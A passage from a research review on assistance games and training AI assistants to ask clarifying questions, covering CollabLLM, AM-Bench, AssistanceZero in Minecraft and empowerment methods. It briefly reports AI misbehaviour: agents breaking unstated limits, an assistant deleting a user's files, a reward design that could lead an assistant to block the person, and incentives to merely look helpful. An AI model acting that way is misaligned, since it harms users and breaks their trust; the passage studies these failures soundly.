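| Always asks, then trained with a single-turn reward model | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
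| Always asks, then trained on later answers | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later answers | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The single-turn reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons, was little help in picking good clarifying questions. Labels from later turns worked much better. But asking improved on answering directly almost as much when the user's question was clear as when it was ambiguous, so some of the gain probably came from hints in the users' replies.

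The models were also poor at deciding when to ask. In judging which questions were ambiguous, a Llama 2 version agreed with human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random. The labelling rule may not help, because it ranks asking below answering directly only when the two tie. If 95% of users want a copy-edit, the rule still ranks asking higher, whereas in the writing example the assistant should stop asking at 90%.

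In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani and colleagues (2024) compared whole conversations instead of single replies. They argue that raters can hardly tell whether a chatbot should answer or ask for details until they see how the user reacts. At each point in a conversation, their algorithm estimates how likely the finished conversation is to be preferred, and it uses these estimates to identify which replies helped.

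In the main test, a model playing a teacher taught a model playing a student without being told how the student preferred to learn. Google's Gemini Ultra judged the conversations. Those from multi-turn RLHF beat those from single-turn RLHF 82% of the time with 3-billion-parameter models, but only 55% of the time with 770-million-parameter models. A variant that learned from direct comparisons between its own conversations, without a reward model, beat single-turn RLHF 95% of the time with the larger models and 72% with the smaller ones.

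Shani and colleagues also tried labelling single replies by continuing the conversation after each one and comparing the endings. This worked no better than having the judge estimate each reply's effect on the conversation. They suggest that labels from continued conversations become wrong as the policy changes, because a question is useful only if the policy then uses the answer well.

They tested the same algorithms on a simulated car dealer that was rewarded for the price the customer paid, not for how well the sale suited her.

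### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, built a multi-turn reward that depends on what the user wants. GPT-4o-mini played a user with a hidden goal g, such as an article she wanted to write, and the assistant saw only her messages. To score a possible reply m, the method continues the conversation for a few turns and calculates

MR(m) = E[ R(h, m, f | g) ]

where h is the conversation so far, f is a simulated continuation, and E is the average over continuations. R adds a measure of how well the result meets the goal to a language model's rating of the interaction, then subtracts up to 1 point for the amount of text the user has to read and write.

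In one example, a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The original model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, wrote one that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which she hadn't requested. The CollabLLM version asked about her preferences first. A language model judging immediate helpfulness rated the original model's answer higher. Both replies scored zero on a test of immediate success, because one was wrong and the other wasn't an answer. A measure that looked two or three turns ahead gave the question a much higher score. This is only one example, but it directly shows how single-turn scoring can penalize clarifying questions.

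The training improved results on all three kinds of task in the study. On difficult mathematics problems, for instance, the original model got 11.0% right by the end of the conversation. Prompting it to ask questions raised this to 12.5%, and the best version of the training raised it to 16.5%.

Wu and colleagues then took a model trained on programming conversations and tested it on a different set of questions, some of them ambiguous.

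| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |

This is an improvement only if users are unclear often enough. In the 60/40 example, asking a necessary question gains 3 points and asking an unnecessary one loses 1. At those values, CollabLLM's pattern of asking questions is better than GPT-4o's only if more than about 17% of requests are ambiguous.

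The study also had 201 people each write a document with one of three anonymous assistants. Compared with the original Llama model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People also finished 15.6% faster with CollabLLM than with the model prompted to ask questions. One participant said the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over", and some people had a similar complaint about CollabLLM. This is still better evidence than the simulations, because real users had to deal with the questions.

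### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A clarifying question is useful only if the assistant can use the answer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

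All 15 models did worse when the pieces arrived over several turns, by 39% on average. When the same pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording wasn't the problem. The models' best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

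The user revealed more information whether or not the assistant asked, so an assistant could have done well just by waiting and revising its answer. Instead, the models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own guesses. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6 when a final message repeated all the information. It scored 90.9 when given the same information without the earlier conversation, so having that conversation in context still lowered its score.

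Newer models have improved a little. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant's own earlier replies make it do worse when an instruction is split across messages. In conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, they replaced the earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the assistant write its last reply again. Scores rose by an average of only 2.7 points out of 100. In 237 conversations where splitting the instruction had hurt the result, they replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement helped in 64% of these conversations, but they tried about six per conversation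 and most made no difference. The earlier replies therefore explain some of the loss, but probably not most of it.

In assistance-game terms, these models update their beliefs badly. The experiments don't show that RLHF is responsible, since they didn't compare models trained in different ways.

### When deployed assistants ask

Developers now tell their models to ask clarifying questions. OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a similar instruction to state assumptions and ask when appropriate, which OpenAI classes as a guideline.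 Neither instruction specifies how uncertain the assistant should be before it asks.

Some products set aside time for questions. *SpecBench* (2026) describes a planning mode in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, in which the agent and the developer agree on a specification before the agent writes any code. This resembles the two-phase problem, except that the developer can still step in later.

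*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with models that customers use through Anthropic's API. A summary by the software company Darwin AI, *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. When it stops, it does so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to clarify a vague request 13% of the time. Another summary, jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, reports that on complex tasks Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

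These figures suggest that a deployed agent asks more questions when it has more to be unsure about. But hard tasks also tend to take longer, which gives the agent more chances to ask. The figures also don't measure how often the agent should have asked but didn't.

Controlled tests can measure this because the researchers know what information they removed. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each of underspecified office work and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, late enough that a wrong assumption could already have wasted a lot of effort.

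The largest of these tests, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks. Each task had one complete set of instructions and six incomplete or ambiguous ones. The study tested each model with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context.

When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and the experiment gave them no reply. When the limits on what they could do were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected those limits fell by 73 points. Some of these runs broke limits that nobody had told the agent about, so the result doesn't show that agents ignore instructions.

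Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions. This recovered unfinished work but left most of the violations. The agents seem to ask when they can't continue, and much less often when they could continue in a way the user wouldn't allow. An assistant that asked according to the value of information would ask in both cases. How often agents asked also depended more on the harness than on the model, so training only partly explains the behavior users see.

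Developers can also train agents to ask better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) used 700 underspecified software tasks to measure which missing information most affected success, and studied which questions a simulated user could answer. It then used both results to train a model to ask clarifying questions. The model chooses questions much as an ideal assistant would, except that it asks them all before it starts work.

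### Memory and personalization

Some assistants keep notes about a user between conversations. In an assistance game, such notes would be evidence about θ, and a good note would save the user from answering the same question again.

Suppose the assistant has a note that the user prefers copy-edits. If the note is current, it is right 95% of the time, so copy-editing at once scores 9.5 on average, compared with 9 for asking first. If the note is out of date and she again wants a copy-edit only 60% of the time, copy-editing at once scores 6 on average. An assistant that can't tell which notes are current should skip the question only if at least 86% of them are.

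The available tests mostly measure whether a model can find and use what a user said earlier. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested personal agents on evidence from earlier in a conversation, both after the conversation grew very long and after software compressed it. GPT-5 used the evidence correctly throughout in 76 of 100 cases. Open models did much worse. By the benchmark's measure of degradation, Qwen3-VL-30B lost 43% and the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B lost 98%.

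Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* on a broader test that includes remembering instructions and using earlier information. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 65.67, of the models that their employer, Scale Labs, had tested by March 2026.

Finding an old message is easier than inferring the user's preferences from it. If she asked for a copy-edit last month because the report was due in an hour, the assistant could retrieve that request and still wrongly conclude that she wants only a copy-edit today. Neither test measures this kind of mistake.

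### Is a simulator with a hidden goal an assistance game?

CollabLLM's training problem fits the definition of an assistance POMDP quite closely. The simulated user's goal is θ, GPT-4o-mini is the human model, and a single policy has to both infer the goal and help the user while observing only the user's messages. The reward depends on the user's real goal and on the effort the conversation takes. Zhang and colleagues' method is a smaller example, with at most one question and one answer. The network doesn't need an explicit probability distribution over goals, because the definition describes only the problem, not how the policy solves it.

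CollabLLM is still a rough approximation of an assistance game. It looks only a few turns ahead, so it gives no credit to a question whose answer becomes useful much later. Its rating of the interaction doesn't depend on the user's goal, so a policy can sometimes get a high rating without helping her. The simulated user doesn't learn how the assistant interprets her, so the problem has one decision-maker instead of the two in CIRL. Shani and colleagues' teaching task is further from an assistance game, because the judge compared conversations by general standards of good teaching and its instructions didn't include the student's hidden preference.

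All three projects used PPO, DPO or similar algorithms, so developers can get much closer to an assistance game without replacing the standard pipeline. They have to add a user who replies during training and a score that depends on what she wanted. But the models in these experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, and the results don't show how companies train their main products. Claude Code may ask more questions on hard tasks because of this kind of training, or because raters and written principles favoured good questions.

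AM-Bench's scoring programs check each result against the complete instructions, so they could supply the score for such training. If a simulated user answered its questions, an agent could score higher by asking about limits it might otherwise break.

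## AssistanceZero and later attempts to train assistance games

CollabLLM used standard training algorithms on something close to an assistance game, but it looked only a few turns ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a game with up to 1,500 steps and far more possible goals, and found that PPO hardly worked. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, worked and is probably the best evidence so far that assistance-game training can succeed on a large problem.

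### A house only the user can see

In the Minecraft game, a person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. Both can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, and they have no other way to communicate.

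The blueprint is θ, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, compared with 226 folders in the largest test by Fern and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues took the houses from a dataset of buildings people made in Minecraft and set some aside for testing.

The shared reward for a step is how much the step reduces the minimum number of placements and removals needed to turn the current grid into the blueprint. A correct placement or removal therefore earns 1 point, and an incorrect one loses 1. Some jobs, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the house, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

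### Why PPO learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO while holding the human model fixed. The human model was a network trained to imitate people, and working alone it completed 71% of an average house, with 200 placements and removals. The four main versions of the PPO assistant built between 0% and 7% of the house. In a wider search of 21 configurations, the worst scored −14% because it damaged more than it built.

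Suppose an untrained assistant places blocks at random and gets one in ten right. It loses an average of 0.8 points per block, whereas doing nothing loses none, so it first learns to stop building. The reward is still very noisy later in training, because a block that is 70% likely to be right loses a point 30% of the time, and the shared reward also includes everything the human does.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks reduced the noise and helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

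### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero's search requires the next state and the reward for each move. In an assistance game, the next state also depends on the human's action, and the reward depends on the hidden parameter θ, so AssistanceZero learns to predict the human's actions and the reward.

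A single recurrent network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs, or heads:

- a policy, which gives a probability for each assistant action;
- a value, which estimates the reward still to come;
- a goal prediction, which gives the probability of each block type in each cell of the blueprint;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

To choose an action, the assistant runs a number of simulated continuations, 100 of them during training:

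1. The search picks an assistant action, favouring actions that have scored well so far, that the policy head considers likely, or that it has seldom tried.
2. It draws a human action from the network's prediction and works out the resulting grid.
3. It calculates the reward for the step, averaged over the predicted blueprints.
4. It repeats this until it reaches a new position, uses the value head to estimate the rest, and adds the result to its record of every action along the way.

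The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often. For example, if the network gives a cell a 45% chance of being stone, placing stone there is worth 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1, so waiting is better. If the person then builds stone on both sides and the probability rises to 80%, placing stone is worth 0.6. The network predicts the goal again after each simulated human action, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting.

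Training alternates between playing games with the simulated human and adjusting the network to reduce the average over time steps of

λ₁·KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂·(V − G)² − λ₃·log p(θ | h) + λ₄·KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ | h)) − λ₅·log p(aᴴ | h)

where h is the history and the λs are weights. The terms have the following effects:

- The first moves the policy π towards the choices of the search, which are usually better because the search looks ahead.
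- The second moves the value estimate V towards G, the discounted reward that followed.
- The third raises the probability that the network gives to the true blueprint.
- The fourth penalizes departures from the prediction that the network made when it first collected the data, since it otherwise overfits to the houses it has seen most recently.
- The fifth raises the probability that it gives to the human's actual next action.

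With the same imitator that PPO had failed with, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. A version without recurrent layers, which provide memory, built nothing useful, as expected when evidence about the blueprint is spread over many steps. In a smaller test, removing the fourth term lowered the assistant's share from 25% to 18%, though the margins of error overlap.

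### Choosing a simulated person

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with help from an experienced player, and compared eight models of human behavior. Two were trained with reinforcement learning solely to build efficiently. Three were trained to imitate the recordings, one using the solo sessions, one the assisted sessions and one both. The last three, called piKL models, combined each imitation model with tree search to choose actions that earned reward but that a person might plausibly take.

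The table compares four of the models with real people building alone. The first column shows the typical probability each model gave to a person's actual next action, calculated from the model's prediction error.

| Human model | Typical probability of the real action | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 0.0005% | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 0.1% | 97% | 100% |
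| Imitation, all sessions | 15% | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning, all sessions | 14% | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The efficient models build much faster than people and predict people's actions badly. The imitation models predict single actions well but build too slowly, because each small mistake leads them into situations unlike those in the recordings, where they make more mistakes. Planning corrects this drift with little loss of accuracy. Building speed then closely matches that of people, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues chose how strongly the planner should favour reward with that match in mind.

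They then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall and the two efficient models the worst, which agrees with what Carroll and colleagues had found in *Overcooked*. Three of the eight test partners were piKL models, so the result needed checking with real people.

### Results with simulated and real people

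For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL model trained on all the sessions. They also built two baselines from the same recordings. The first learned to predict an imitator's actions without seeing the blueprint, much as an autocomplete tool predicts code. The second was the same network after supervised fine-tuning on the experienced player's actions.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Human actions |
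| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 245 |
| Prediction only | 2.3% | 240 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human about 65 actions. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine assisted sessions to learn from, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings. AssistanceZero trained for about 8 million simulated steps, with the true blueprint as a training label at each step. Its advantage mainly shows how much a simulator and known blueprints can add to a few recordings. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning would fall short with plenty of data.

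In the human study, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human assistant, in varying orders. They were told nothing about the assistants. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

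Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one session, shown in a video by Laidlaw and colleagues, the assistant built the walls one block too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant helped break the rest, though nobody had programmed it to do so. The assistant can't ask questions in the game, so the study doesn't test the clarifying questions that make assistance games attractive for language models.

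The AssistanceZero experiment also does not compare assistance games with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues give three reasons: single steps in Minecraft are hard to judge, RLHF methods usually assume there is no second player, and supervised fine-tuning alone often comes close to RLHF in language models. The last reason is weak here, because the fine-tuned assistant built only 3% of a house and RLHF might have done much better. The experiment is good evidence that assistance games can beat imitation when human data is scarce, but it does not show whether they can beat RLHF.

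### Separating prediction from action again

AssistanceZero succeeded by separating predicting the human's goal from acting on that prediction, which assistance games were meant to unite. Laidlaw and colleagues believe PPO failed because it had to learn both at once from the same noisy reward. AssistanceZero uses the true blueprints as training targets for its goal predictions, then plans with those predictions. This looks like a return to RLHF's division between a reward model and a policy.

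The main difference is that RLHF stops learning about the person before policy training starts, while AssistanceZero revises its prediction whenever the person places a block and plans for later revisions. According to the theorem by Shah and colleagues, the loss in reward learning comes from ending communication early, which AssistanceZero doesn't do. Any agent in a POMDP can use separate parts to update its belief and act on it without losing reward.

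A reward model estimates how much raters in general would like a response, while AssistanceZero's goal head assigns probabilities to what the current user might be building, rather than making a single best guess.

Simulation also avoids the shortage of labels that kept Ziegler and colleagues from merging the reward model and the policy. In the Minecraft game, every episode comes with its blueprint, so one network can learn all four outputs together.

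Learning to predict the goal wasn't enough without search. When Laidlaw and colleagues used PPO to train assistants that also predicted the blueprint, none built more than 3% of the house. But search seems to matter only during training, since the finished AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house whether it searched or just followed its policy head. It can therefore run as a single policy that chooses actions based on the history, as in the original theory.

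### From blocks to conversations

In Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal for language models, one model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges the result. This setup has the same structure as the Minecraft game. The conversation so far is the state, each message is an action, and the task description is θ. The user decides when to stop, and the assistant's reward depends on the result of the whole conversation. Fine-tuning the user model on real conversations could make it more lifelike.

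Several groups have since tried something similar. The closest is probably *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). The paper used a language model to summarize what users wanted in real chatbot conversations, gave these summaries to a simulated user, and trained assistants by reinforcement learning over several turns. The judge could see the hidden intent, as the proposal requires.

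In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), only the simulated user sees the intended meaning of an ambiguous question, and the assistant is told how heavily to weigh different penalties. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) rewards task performance and subtracts a penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages. Both set-ups are assistance POMDPs, though neither paper calls them that.

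*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter assistants with GRPO and compared two sources of reward, a separate judge and the simulated user's own evaluation. All the trained assistants improved on a test that checks responses against a list of requirements, and the simulated user's evaluation worked better than the judge while using less computing power. But rewarding an assistant based on a user's evaluation, even a simulated user's, brings back the incentive to look helpful that Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to remove.

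No published project appears to have trained a language model with AssistanceZero. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, say that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle conversations and goals expressed in natural language. In Minecraft, the value of a block depends only on what belongs in that cell, so the network can predict each cell separately and never has to compare 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The quality of a report, however, isn't a sum of separate scores for its words.

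Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define an assistance game for conversation and approximate its solution while the model is in use, without training it. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and asks one only if the expected improvement is worth the user's effort.

Unlike most earlier methods, their method allows for users who correct the assistant after it acts. Suppose the writing assistant is 75% sure that the user wants a copy-edit. The right version is worth 10 points, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking first loses 1 point. If the user can't correct a wrong version, the assistant should ask, because asking yields 9 points and acting yields 7.5 on average. If she can correct it at a loss of 2 points, acting first yields 10 − 0.25 × 2 = 9.5 on average, so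 the assistant should start work without asking.

On a test of planning household tasks, the method satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions. It also asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. These results suggest that laboratories could get some of the benefit of assistance games without changing how they train their models, though each reply would require more computation.

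### How well any efficient method can do

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee that it finds a good policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove guarantees for their simpler, repeated game, in which θ can change from round to round. Their full definition of assistance regret includes a number α between 0 and 1:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned)

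Their algorithms make the average regret per round shrink towards zero for α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.632), so in the long run the pair earns at least 63.2% of what the best pair would have earned.

This factor comes from diminishing returns. An assistant's policy amounts to a list with one response for each thing the human can do, and she picks the entry that best suits her θ. A useful entry adds less when the list already has good ones. For instance, a list that covers copy-editing and rebuilding gains little from a response for light rebuilding. Efficient algorithms can get within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the best possible result for problems of this kind. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor in their game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

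The limit applies to the worst case, so assistants won't necessarily lose 37% of the possible reward in practice. In the positive result, regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of actions. With ten actions for each player, that factor is about 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee is therefore of little use until the players have completed hundreds of millions of rounds. If the players agree on a code in advance, the rate improves to √T.

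The assistant also sees the reward after each round, which the robot in CIRL never does. The human has to follow a prescribed algorithm that seldom changes her signals, so the approach still has the old problem that nobody can program the user.

### Reading one action as a signal

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies games in which one action by the human can settle what she wants. In its example, two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot each add one. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A correctly placed block earns 1 point, and a misplaced one loses 1.

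Suppose the robot is 80% sure she wants the second shape, but she wants the first and places her block at the side. If the robot models her as acting alone, it calculates that half the people who want the second shape would also start there. Its belief in the first shape rises only from 20% to 33%, so it puts its own block on top. If she had started on top, it would have placed its block at the side and still built the second shape, so no first move gets her the shape she wants.

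The proposed robot assumes that the person anticipates this. Someone who wanted the second shape would place the first block on top, because that leaves the robot in no doubt. The robot therefore infers from a block at the side that the person wants the first shape. If every goal has its own signal and signalling loses no reward, one round of this reasoning gives the best policies for the whole game and is fast to compute.

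The human still has to reason as the robot expects. With the same rewards and probabilities, the average scores are:

| | She acts as if alone | She anticipates the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot assumes she acts alone | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot assumes she is signalling | 1.2 | 2 |

The paper argues that a robot that looks for signals gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong. This is true for someone who wants the first shape, since she can now get it, but people who want the second shape and don't know about the signal are worse off. The paper tests its claim only on this example, with simulated players, so it doesn't show which kind of person is more common.

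### Helping without inferring the goal

Other researchers try to avoid inferring goals altogether by training an assistant to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions influence what happens later. Shallow Review lists five outputs under the research agenda *Assistance games, assistive agents*, and two of them take this approach.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to coding assistants. They credit *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) with a version of the objective that is easier to learn at scale, but note that earlier work mostly used simple grids and video games.

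The Empower method starts from programs people have already written. It picks a random point in a program and uses a language model to calculate how predictable the following text is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop. The fourth is probably a real decision, so the assistant leaves it to the programmer.

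In tests with a simulated programmer, Empower raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over supervised fine-tuning. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred Empower to a strong baseline. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, although it made 38% fewer, and they later deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower needs no ratings, simulated users or answer key for training, so it costs much less to train than the other methods here.

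Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of an assistance game that uses the user's influence as a proxy for her unknown reward. Empowerment suits a programmer who is at the keyboard and ready to make the next decision. But someone who types "fix my report" and goes home for the night has left the decisions to the assistant too, and an assistant that stops at the first one will leave the report unfinished.
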